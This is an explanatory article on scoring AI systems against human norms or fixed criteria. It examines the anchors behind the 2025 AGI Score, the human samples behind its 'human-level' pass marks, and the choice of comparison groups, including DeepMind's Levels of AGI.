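# Scoring AI abilities against a well-educated adult or against population norms

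## What it means to score an AI system against people

Evaluators often describe what an AI system can do by giving it a test and reporting its score in human terms. The same score can support quite different reports. Suppose a system answers 34 of 40 algebra questions correctly. An evaluator who has results from a large sample of adults might report that the system did better than 80% of adults. An evaluator who decided beforehand that 32 correct answers show a command of school algebra might report that the system has mastered the material. Both reports are true, and neither follows from the other. If the system were compared with engineers instead, it might beat only a quarter of them, but it would still have passed. Raising the pass mark to 36 would make it fail without changing its rank among adults.

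The difference matters for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the range of abilities that a human mind has. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Astra's reported results include both kinds of measure. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, both on the benchmark's own scale. The testers also found that it needed fewer actions than their median human on 96% of the levels, a comparison that depends on which people they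 recruited.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and awards points for the abilities such an adult has. Understanding what this score means, and what it could have meant instead, requires some vocabulary from the testing of people.

### Ranking people and certifying learning

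During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. The military had a limited number of places and wanted to know who was best, so Glaser compared each trainee's score with the scores of earlier trainees. After the war he took up programmed instruction, a method in which students work through small steps and must complete each one before moving on. Its developers kept revising their materials until practically every student learned what the course was meant to teach. James Popham, a testing scholar, tells this story in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD, and explains that there is nothing to gain from comparing scores when nearly everyone's is close to perfect.

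In a 1963 paper in *American Psychologist*, Glaser separated two ways of reading a score. A **norm-referenced score** shows where a performance falls in the distribution of other people's performances. A **criterion-referenced score** describes what the test-taker can do, judged against a fixed standard. According to Dziuban and Vickery's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1973), an evaluator needs other people's results on the same test for a norm-referenced score, and a previously established standard of performance for a criterion-referenced one. Frederiksen and White recount in their work on intelligent tutoring that schools used norm-referenced tests mainly to select students for a programme or to assess the outcomes of teaching. Criterion-referenced tests were supposed to show teachers which knowledge and skills each student already had, so that they could adapt their teaching.

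Popham illustrates the distinction with spelling. A class spends the year on 250 difficult words, then takes a test on a representative sample of them. A student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the 250 words. This is the criterion-referenced interpretation, and it doesn't depend on how other students do. Under a norm-referenced interpretation, the same score could be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

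In Popham's account, the labels "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" strictly speaking apply to interpretations of test results rather than to tests. A school district can use a mathematics test for years to check whether students have mastered three skills, then compile tables of past results and use the same questions to rank students. Popham also explains that by the end of the 1970s most specialists used "criterion" to mean the domain of knowledge or skill that a test samples, such as the 250 words. Many people take the word to mean the pass mark, and Glaser's own paper was ambiguous, but the pass mark is a separate decision about how much of the domain is enough.

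A test's intended use still shapes which questions go into it. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia-style entry *Norm-Referenced Testing*, tests built for ranking generally keep only questions that between 30% and 70% of students answer correctly. A question that everyone gets right doesn't help rank people, so these tests contain little of what practically all people can do. This is a serious gap when testing an AI system, because the system may fail at things no adult would fail at, and few of the questions would reveal it.

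### Reading a score with numbers

The **reference group** is the set of people with whom the evaluator compares the system. For the algebra test, it is all adults in some country. Nobody can test all of them, so the evaluator tests a **norm sample**, perhaps 2,000 adults chosen to resemble the whole group. Suppose they average 29 correct answers out of 40, with a **standard deviation** (SD) of 6. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of people score within one SD of the average, or between 23 and 35.

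A score of 34 is 5 points above the average, or 5/6 of an SD. That distance in SDs is what allows comparison between tests of different lengths and difficulties. IQ tests express it as a **standard score** on a scale where the average is 100 and each SD is worth 15 points, so 34 correct answers become 100 + 15 × 5/6, or 112.5. The **percentile** is the percentage of the reference group that scores below a given result, and on a bell curve 5/6 of an SD above average corresponds to roughly the 80th. (Some publishers count ties as well, so that the 65th percentile means doing as well as or better than 65% of the norm sample.)

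The **cut score** is the lowest result that counts as passing. In the example it is 32, which the evaluator chose without looking at the sample. Established methods exist for choosing it more carefully. The table applies both readings to several results.

| Correct answers (of 40) | Distance from average | Standard score | Approximate percentile | Cut score of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | −1 SD | 85 | 16th | fail |
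| 29 | 0 | 100 | 50th | fail |
| 32 | +0.5 SD | 107.5 | 69th | pass |
| 34 | +0.83 SD | 112.5 | 80th | pass |
| 40 | +1.83 SD | 127.5 | 97th | pass |

On these numbers, only about three in ten adults reach the cut score, so a fixed standard can have a human label even though most adults fail it. An evaluator who set out to describe "what adults can do" might find this surprising, and would have to test some adults to discover it.

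The last row shows a **ceiling**, the point above which better performance no longer raises the score. A perfect paper on this test gives 127.5, so a system that could solve research problems in algebra would get the same score as a careful student who made no mistakes. Ceilings are a practical problem with current AI models, and they depend on the scoring rule as well as the difficulty of the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find straightforward, arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When the scoring rule allowed several attempts and gave credit for any success, all five reached 100% and the benchmark could no longer separate them. Under a stricter rule that required consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, they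 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A percentile is only as good as the norm sample behind it. The professional standards for testing, as quoted in the teaching notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require publishers to describe the population clearly and to report how and when they sampled it and how many people took part. Norms also become outdated, and publishers usually keep a set for about seven years because making a new one is expensive, according to EBSCO. Most comparisons between AI and people have been less rigorous. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then call the result "human level".

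### Whether human scores carry over to machines

Even with an excellent norm sample, a test score may not mean the same thing for an AI system as for a person. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker completes a pattern in a three-by-three grid of symbols. Psychologists value the test because people who do well on it also tend to do well at other unfamiliar problems. John Burden of the University of Cambridge argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) that this tendency is a fact about people and may not hold for AI systems. Computer programs have outscored most humans on such puzzles since the 1990s, but their designers had first translated the grids into a convenient form, and the programs could do little else. A program at the 95th percentile has done better on the puzzles than 95% of people, but it does not necessarily have the reasoning ability of a person at that percentile.

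Burden also doubts that norm-referenced measurement suits AI when the comparison group is other AI systems, because there are few leading models, they change constantly, and it is unclear which of them would belong to one population. Burden would therefore move AI evaluation towards fixed standards, but admits that these are harder to build. Saying how much of an ability is sufficient requires understanding the ability, whereas test-takers can be ranked without a very good understanding of what the test measures. Most of the tools psychologists have for measuring intelligence, including I.Q., are norm-referenced.

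This argument is a stronger objection to ranking models among themselves than to ranking them among people, since humans form a reasonably stable population. Romero and colleagues try to keep both kinds of information. They start from fixed descriptions of how demanding a question is, for instance in logical reasoning, and estimate what share of the world's population could answer questions at each level. They accept that difficulty might work differently in people and machines, but cite evidence that errors in the two are correlated when researchers have a good measure of difficulty, as with addition problems and anagrams. This evidence gives some reassurance about individual questions, but it doesn't resolve the worry in the Raven's example that success on one type of question may not show a general ability.

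A fixed standard does not avoid this step either. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but Burden notes that this does not show it could practise law as a human lawyer does. The exam tests part of what lawyers need, and examiners rely on people who pass to have much of the rest. Criterion-referenced claims are safest when they stay close to the domain the test sampled, as with the 250 spelling words. "General intelligence" is a far broader domain, so claims about it are less safe.

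### CHC theory and the AGI Score

To break general intelligence into testable parts, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human cognitive abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, and divides these into many narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. Psychologists arrived at the hierarchy through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at five others, the method treats the six as signs of a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe CHC as the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and almost all the major individually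 administered intelligence tests now draw on it. The paper cites critics of the theory but doesn't discuss their objections. Because factor analysis works on differences between people, it will hardly detect an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree, even if a machine lacks that ability entirely.

The AGI Score turns this map into a total between 0% and 100%, with ten domains worth 10% each. Three of them cover memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, auditory processing and visual processing. Within each domain, the paper lists narrower abilities with example tasks, and a system earns points for those it can handle. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received the full 10% in mathematics and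 in reading and writing, but 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. The paper weights the domains equally to favour breadth, so a system can't make up for missing memory with extra skill in mathematics.

GPT-5's 57% is the share of the available points that it earned. It does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults, or that it has 57% of an adult's intelligence in any sense that psychologists would recognise. The AGI Score is therefore criterion-referenced in form. Yet the definition describes full marks by naming a kind of person. Full marks stand for the capabilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals", not the combined knowledge of all such individuals. The performance that a scheme ties to a particular score is its **anchor**, and here the anchor for 100% is a well-educated adult. Testing whether the tasks match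 that anchor would require finding out how many well-educated adults can do them.

Anyone who builds or uses a score of this kind has to decide which people it refers to. "Adults" could mean everyone in the world over 18, the adults of one country or people with a university degree, and the same AI system will look stronger or weaker depending on the choice. The evaluator must also choose whether to report the system's place among those people or its mastery of a fixed set of tasks. If the comparison is with graduates, full marks could require what the average graduate can do, what nine in ten graduates can do, or what a graduate can do on a good day in their own subject. On the algebra test, these could easily be 36, 31 and 40. Early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level because, as Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, told the journalist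 George Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point" (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). A score that stops at 100% gives the same mark to a system that just reaches the human level in mathematics and to one that proves theorems no human has proved, so the evaluator has to decide whether the difference should count.

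## What full marks require in the 2025 definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues made these decisions separately for each ability and set them out in ten appendices, one per domain. The phrase "well-educated adult" determines few of the pass marks, so readers need the appendices to know what an AGI Score of 100% means. Some pass marks are percentiles and others are exam grades, but the largest group of numerical pass marks consists of fixed scores on AI benchmarks.

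### How a system earns points

A person, rather than a program, gives a system its AGI Score, which is out of 100%. The 2025 definition describes tasks and gives examples, and the grader judges whether the system can do them, with the help of the best tests available at the time. The definition allows for different graders to reach different totals for the same system, and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgements are reasonable.

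For many abilities, the appendices also name a test and a pass mark. Reaching the mark is sometimes enough to earn the points and sometimes only necessary. A system that scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both points for arithmetic unless the grader finds that it memorised the answers or fails when the questions change slightly. To earn the point for planning, a system must reach 90% on two planning benchmarks, but a grader who remained unconvinced could still withhold it. "A Definition of AGI" usually treats good scores on datasets as necessary but not sufficient. It warns that companies sometimes train systems on questions close to those in a test, and advises graders to reword questions or find similar ones.

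Full marks depend on how the tests are combined as well as on the pass marks. Science is worth 2 points, and a system earns both by showing proficiency in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could get full marks without knowing any physics. The same rule applies to social science, with five subjects to choose from, and to history, with four. Visual reasoning is also worth 2 points, but a system must be proficient at everything listed, which includes scoring above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of these benchmarks tests reading clock faces, so a system that couldn't read clocks would get no points for visual reasoning, even if it was good at rotating shapes and reading charts.

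### The anchors, ability by ability

The table sorts the 100 points by the kind of anchor behind them. Each point appears once, under the most specific pass mark the appendices give for it. Some assignments are debatable. For instance, perception is listed under fixed benchmark results, although only two of its five tasks have a numerical pass mark.

| Kind of anchor | What full marks require | People behind the anchor | Points |
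|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices (the 50th earns half marks) | "A human population" | 4 |
| Published "human-level" result | 86% on LogiQA 2.0; 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench; word error below 5.83% on clean and 12.69% on noisy LibriSpeech recordings | Students for LogiQA and FANToM; unnamed for the others | 8 |
| Average or typical adult | At least average speed on ten simple tasks; at least typical fluency in producing ideas, words and drawings | Well-educated adults, with no figures for their performance | 15 |
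| Exam grade | 5 on Advanced Placement exams in two subjects per area; 4 out of 6 on GRE writing | Candidates for the exams | 9 |
| Fixed benchmark result | For example, over 95% on GSM8K, over 85% on PIQA, and a hallucination rate under 5% on SimpleQA | None named | 24 |
| Cut-off on a psychological test | Fewer than 15 errors in card sorting; a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds; at least 85% on a dual n-back test | None named | 3 |
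| Grader's judgement | Success on example tasks, as in calculus, voice and long-term memory storage | None named | 37 |

Only the 15 points in the third row depend directly on the performance of well-educated adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for it. One speed task is to draw as many rough circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds, and one fluency task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. To award these points properly, a grader would have to find out how many circles and pencil uses the average or typical well-educated adult manages.

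Average performance also earns different marks for different abilities. An exactly average well-educated adult gets full marks for speed. On Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles, a person at the 50th percentile gets half marks and has to outperform 90% of the population for the rest. The appendices contain no explanation of this difference. The authors share Burden's doubt that success on the matrices shows a general ability in machines. That doubt is a reason to give the domain no more weight than the others, but it doesn't explain why the matrices have a higher bar.

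Advanced Placement (AP) exams are taken mostly by American secondary-school students hoping for university credit. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the top grade, 5, often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. These are young people who chose the subject and studied it recently, so they differ quite a lot from adults in general and even from graduates. A system needs a 5 in six subjects to get all 6 points for science, social science and history. An adult with a good degree may not have studied six such subjects, or may have forgotten them. The GRE is an admissions test for graduate schools, so its candidates are closer to the well-educated adults in the definition. A 4 on its essay-writing task is enough for all 3 points for writing.

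The fixed benchmark thresholds are mostly round numbers between 80% and 95%, and aren't derived from human results. A higher threshold isn't necessarily harder to meet. The 55% that suggests proficiency on LongBench v2, which has questions about long documents, may well be harder to reach than 85% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. The threshold for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, limits how often a system makes things up but doesn't require it to know much, since a system that declined to answer every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

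The appendices don't give the share of people who reach the psychological cut-offs, which look like human standards because the tests were made for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker must work out a sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong", then notice when the rule changes without warning. In a dual n-back test, the test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds, and reports when the current item in either stream matches the one two steps earlier. Human data could provide an anchor for both tests.

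Results on the Stroop task can also conflict with the general rule for fluency, which requires at least the performance of a typical well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the task to test how quickly a system can name things. People are slower to name the colour of a printed word when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and the Stroop effect is the size of this delay. Because the effect is a difference between two response times, a system that named every colour slowly but steadily could pass the task and still fail the general rule.

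More than a third of the points have no numerical pass mark of this kind, including all 10 for long-term memory storage. In one storage task, a system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about its plot after 48 hours' worth of other experience, in a new session so that it can't look back at the text. Another task does have a numerical target, which is to recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words while adding few others. For most of the remaining tasks, the grader decides how many mistakes are too many. Grading GPT-4 and GPT-5 was easy because neither retained anything appreciable between sessions. It will be harder to grade a system that remembers most of a story but misses a motive or confuses two characters.

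Because the grading leaves room for judgement, it is also important that the questions test the intended ability. One working-memory task is to watch a film of up to three hours and answer questions about it. In a forum discussion of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, a commenter gave the example questions to a DeepSeek model without showing it any of the films. The model answered one question correctly in two out of three attempts, failed another every time, and got a third right once the commenter specified the *Star Wars* film. This was one person's informal trial with four questions, but it shows why a grader should check what a system can answer from general knowledge before crediting it with watching a film.

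### The people behind the "human-level" figures

The appendices label five pass marks "human-level". These seem to be the best-grounded pass marks, because each appears to be a score that people achieved. For two of the benchmarks, the original papers describe who those people were.

An AI system earns 2 points for deduction by scoring 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a collection of logic problems with four possible answers each. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, reported that three postgraduate students averaged the same score on 500 randomly selected problems from the original version. Its 8,678 problems came from China's national civil service examination and were translated by five professional English speakers. Counting a problem as solved if at least one student got it right raised the score to 95%, which Liu and colleagues called the ceiling.

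Five hundred problems are plenty for estimating how well these three students do, but a different three could easily have averaged 80% or 92%, so the sample is far too small to estimate how well postgraduates do, let alone well-educated adults. The civil service candidates for whom examiners wrote the problems might also have scored differently. LogiQA 2.0 is a revised dataset from 2023, so the 86% measured on the original can serve as a human result for the pass mark only if the revision left the difficulty about the same.

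Using the average rather than the ceiling fits the definition. The 95% ceiling is the score three people reach by pooling their correct answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject a standard built from the combined abilities of many educated people.

Full marks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, require 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions about conversations in which characters come and go. In one, the others talk about Linda's golden retriever while Kailey is out getting coffee. The test-taker has read the whole conversation and must remember that Kailey hasn't heard what breed the dog is. Questions come in sets about the same piece of information, because a system that answers one correctly and another wrongly may not be following who knows what.

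The human result came from eleven volunteers, graduate students in computer science. They worked through 32 sets, with one person per set, and got every question right in 28 of them, or 87.5%. A pass mark with a decimal place suggests more precision than 32 sets can provide. One more set with a mistake would have lowered the figure to 84.4%, and one fewer would have raised it to 90.6%. Even if the sets were independent random samples of how such students perform, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 95%.

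The human and machine results also cover somewhat different questions. The volunteers answered three types of question in each set. Kim and colleagues considered it redundant to ask them whether each character knew the answer, yes or no, after they had listed the characters who did. The models had to get the yes-or-no questions right as well. On this measure, GPT-4's best result was 26.6%, and a smaller model trained on FANToM conversations reached 53.7%, even though such training could raise scores on individual question types to the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for an "accuracy level" of 87.5% without specifying the measure. Reaching that level on single questions would be much easier than reaching it on complete sets.

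The pass marks for speech recognition look the most exact. The word error rate is roughly the number of mistakes in a transcript as a share of the words spoken. A system earns 2 points for a rate below 5.83% on the clean audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech, and 2 more for a rate below 12.69% on the harder ones. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say who the human transcribers were, or who took ToMBench. It would matter a lot whether the transcribers were trained professionals who could replay each recording or people working quickly for a small fee.

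Students are a reasonable choice if the target is a well-educated adult, and in that respect the LogiQA and FANToM figures fit the definition better than a percentile of an unspecified population does. But the student samples are very small, and they are convenience samples of the kind Romero and colleagues criticize. Leaving ToMBench aside, the pass marks for 4 of the 10 points in on-the-spot reasoning are based on fourteen students.

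### GPT-5's seven points for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines. It is a useful example because it contains four kinds of anchor. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 in this domain, and GPT-5 scored 7.

| Ability | Pass mark for full marks | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 2 of 4 |
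| Theory of mind | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2 of 2 |
| Planning | 90% on Natural Plan and on the BlocksWorld part of PlanBench | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors in card sorting | 0 of 1 |

Induction means finding the rule behind a pattern. The 2025 definition of AGI tests it with two sets of matrices, which are kept private so that systems can't have seen the answers in training. Each set has a visual version and a version described in words. For each format, a system's percentile is averaged across the two sets. An average below 50 earns no points, one from 50 up to 90 earns 1 point, and one of 90 or above earns 2.

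GPT-5 may have earned its 2 points by scoring above average but below the 90th percentile in both formats, or by reaching the 90th percentile in one and falling below average in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues published the points without the percentiles, so both remain possible. The table shows how the total for reasoning would change, with the other abilities unchanged, if full marks required only the 50th percentile or if nothing below the 90th counted.

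| GPT-5's results on the matrices | Published rule | Full marks at the 50th percentile | No marks below the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 50th and 90th in both formats | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| At least the 90th in one, below the 50th in the other | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the first case, GPT-5 could get anything from half marks to nearly full marks for reasoning with the same answers. Under a scoring rule anchored to the average person, it would appear to have almost no weaknesses in this domain apart from adapting to changing rules. In the second case, the total doesn't change, even though a system that solves puzzles well in words but badly in pictures has an obvious weakness.

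The choice of population would also affect the score. Suppose graduates score half a standard deviation higher on average than the general population on these puzzles, with the same spread. A result at the 90th percentile of the general population would then be at about the 78th percentile of graduates, and would earn 1 point instead of 2. A result at the 60th percentile would drop to about the 40th and earn no points. The phrase "a human population" allows either comparison, but graduates are arguably the more natural group for a definition that mentions a well-educated adult.

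Scoring is less flexible for the other abilities, where GPT-5 got either full marks or none. If the pass mark for deduction were the 95% that at least one of three students achieved, GPT-5 might lose 2 points, depending on how far above 86% it scored. Planning has no human baseline. One type of problem is to plan a 14-day trip through three European cities that fits a list of direct flights and an appointment with a friend. To set a human standard, a grader would first have to find out how many educated adults solve 90% of such problems. A system loses the card-sorting point whether it makes 15 errors or never works out that the rule has changed.

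### The published scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. The table breaks down its total and GPT-4's by domain.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
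| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 already had all 9 points that depend on exam grades, so GPT-5 could not improve on them. Each model earned 7 of the 16 points for fluency and speed, the abilities that are compared with those of a typical or average well-educated adult. The 30-point difference between the models therefore comes entirely from the remaining abilities. A third of it comes from visual and auditory processing, in which GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound.

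Some of GPT-5's zeros give little indication of how far it was from passing. It earned none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, for which the only numerical test is the 5% limit on SimpleQA. A model with a hallucination rate of 6% would get the same zero as one with a rate of 60%. A cut-off lenient enough for GPT-5 to pass would raise its total to 61% without any change in the model. The speed score also depends on how people use the system. Delays count against it even when it spends them thinking, and GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so a setting that helps with hard problems can make it lose points on simple ones.

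"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that weighting the ten domains equally is one reasonable choice among several, and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Both totals date from 2025 and don't show what current models can do. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only these two. Results on other tests don't convert directly into points, even where they are clearly relevant. "A Definition of AGI" relates the adaptation point, which GPT-5 missed, to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra later did well. A newer model would therefore probably do better at adaptation, but the pass mark is set on a card-sorting test. In 2025 the paper called a score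 of 100% unlikely within the next year because several hard problems remained, including abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, spatial memory, hallucinations and continual learning.

### Who would score 100%?

The definition compares an AI system with "a well-educated adult". In the limitations section, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastery across the tested dimensions, "rather than well-educated in the sense of having a college degree". This is more demanding than a university education, which is what most readers would probably take "well-educated" to mean. Elsewhere they describe the tested capabilities as ones that well-educated people frequently have.

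These statements are compatible if each ability is common on its own and the person who has all of them is rare. Many educated adults write well, many can do calculus, and many have a good ear for music, but fewer can do all three. On this reading the AGI Score has a clear purpose, which is to describe someone without any serious cognitive gaps. The headline definition doesn't convey this. A reader who hears that a system scored 57% against a well-educated adult will probably imagine a comparison with an ordinary graduate, and the actual standard is someone a good deal more accomplished. (Whether any real adults would meet it is a separate matter, which the paper does not test.)

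The pass marks also require different levels of proficiency in different abilities. Full marks require scoring in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, reasoning about as well as three particular postgraduates, and being able to get the top grade in six AP subjects, but only average speed. The algebra and geometry standards come from competition mathematics, and full marks in calculus include functions of several variables. "Mastery" describes those requirements fairly, but not the ones for speed and fluency, which a typical adult would meet. The examples are also in English and sometimes specific to the United States, as the authors acknowledge.

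A later assessment is more favourable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines whether different definitions of AGI could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, including whether the definition states its standard or comparison group precisely enough to test. It rates the 2025 definition "high" on that criterion because the definition specifies the well-educated adult and uses population norms.

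This rating is hard to reconcile with the rule in the same paper's appendix, under which a definition should get only "partial" if it names a comparison group but leaves, for example, its demographic or task boundaries open. Aguilera Briones applies the rule strictly to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gets "partial" because the occupations, costs and quality of work need further specification. "Well-educated adult" leaves comparable gaps, because the definition doesn't specify the country, the age or the amount of schooling. The limitations section also rules out the most obvious way to specify the schooling. Only 4 of the 100 points depend on a percentile in a population, and that population is not described.

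"Partial" would fit the rule better than the higher rating. The best support for the higher rating is that about half of the points have a numerical pass mark, and a grader can apply 95% on GSM8K without settling who counts as well-educated. But the pass marks only make some of the tests precise, and the group of people is still as vague as before. The other half of the points depend on unmeasured averages or on a grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that the tests vary in precision. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and invites other evaluators to contest it.

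Changing the rating would not overturn the 2026 paper's main argument. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The 2025 definition also refers to a well-educated adult, but it requires AI to match such an adult across all ten domains. GPT-5 fails that requirement whichever adults are chosen, because people with any amount of schooling can remember what happened to them two days ago and it cannot. In mathematics or general knowledge, where education matters much more, the same system could be above one group of adults and below another.

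## Choosing the people to compare with

The best comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. A claim that AI has reached human-level general intelligence is about abilities people have in common, so ordinary adults are the natural group. Someone forecasting what AI will do to accountants' jobs should compare it with accountants. Someone asking whether a system could outwit its supervisors should compare it with those supervisors, since the performance of ordinary adults hardly matters to that question.

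### Five groups and their uses

An evaluator who compares a system with all adults doesn't have to decide who counts as educated or skilled, and "human-level" fits this group best because it includes every adult. But most adults have no ability in most specialised skills. More than half of the world's adults can't write a computer program or read Portuguese, so a system could match the median adult in these skills without having either. The comparison works much better for things nearly everybody does, such as following a story or remembering yesterday's conversation.

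A schooling requirement removes people who never had the chance to learn what the test covers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through formal education. Schooling is easy to check, but the level required greatly affects how many people are excluded. According to the US Census figures for 2022 in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), 91% of Americans aged 25 and over had finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. A high-school requirement would therefore exclude 9% of them, and a degree requirement would exclude 63%.

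Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with well-educated adults. This makes it reasonable to test calculus, history and essay-writing, which would be odd things to demand of everybody. The comparison suits a claim that AI has the broad competence of an educated person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and warn that the AGI Score doesn't directly predict automation. The group's main weakness is that researchers can't recruit a sample of it until they decide who counts as well-educated.

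For forecasts about jobs, the relevant people are those who practise the skill. A firm choosing between an AI system and an applicant for a bookkeeping job needs to compare the system with bookkeepers rather than the average graduate. This group has become more important as definitions of AGI have changed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a shift from any task a human can do, including physical ones, to tasks at a computer, and more recently to "economically valuable" ones. But the comparison group changes with every task, so a system's results on different tasks can't be combined into a comparison with any one kind of person.

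Some forecasts also call for a narrower comparison group, or none. One threshold in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is the comprehensive automation of AI research and development. To judge whether a system is close to that threshold, a forecaster would compare it with AI researchers and engineers. Other forecasting models are based on AI's measurable effect on the whole economy, which doesn't require a human comparison group.

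Experts are the right comparison group when the question is whether AI can do what very few people can. Suppose a developer plans to take extra precautions once a system becomes good at designing cyberattacks. If the system were compared with the median adult, who can't design a cyberattack, the precautions would start as soon as it could design even a crude one. But experts are scarce and expensive to recruit, and tests written for a wider public often can't distinguish a good expert from an excellent one. A system less skilled than experts may also be dangerous, since it could still help someone who knows much less.

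### The percentile bands in "Levels of AGI"

The best-known attempt to connect comparison groups to different purposes is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A general system gets a level by reaching the required performance on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Required performance | What Morris and colleagues associated with it |
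|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Many earlier definitions of AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Economic disruption and job losses |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's definition of AGI; concerns about extreme risks |
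| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Superintelligence; concerns about extreme risks |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested. On a test of English writing, for example, a system is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English, so it gets no credit for outperforming people who can't do the task. Moving from level 1 to level 2 therefore changes the comparison group as well as raising the required performance, because level 1 refers to an unskilled person.

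A level 2, or "Competent", AGI has to be at least as good as the median chess player at chess, the median translator at translation, the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping, and so on across most cognitive tasks. This requirement is modest on any single task, but no human can meet it across most of them. It comes close to requiring the combined abilities of many people, a standard that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided.

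The evaluator still has to decide how much skill qualifies a person for the comparison. Suppose that 100 people in a village know the rules of chess, and the best 20 form a club. A system that beats the weakest 70 is at the 70th percentile of people who know the rules and would count as Competent, but it would come last among club members. Aguilera Briones rates the precision of the levels as only "partial" because the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. Morris and colleagues acknowledged many of the gaps, including that they proposed no benchmark and had not decided which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass.

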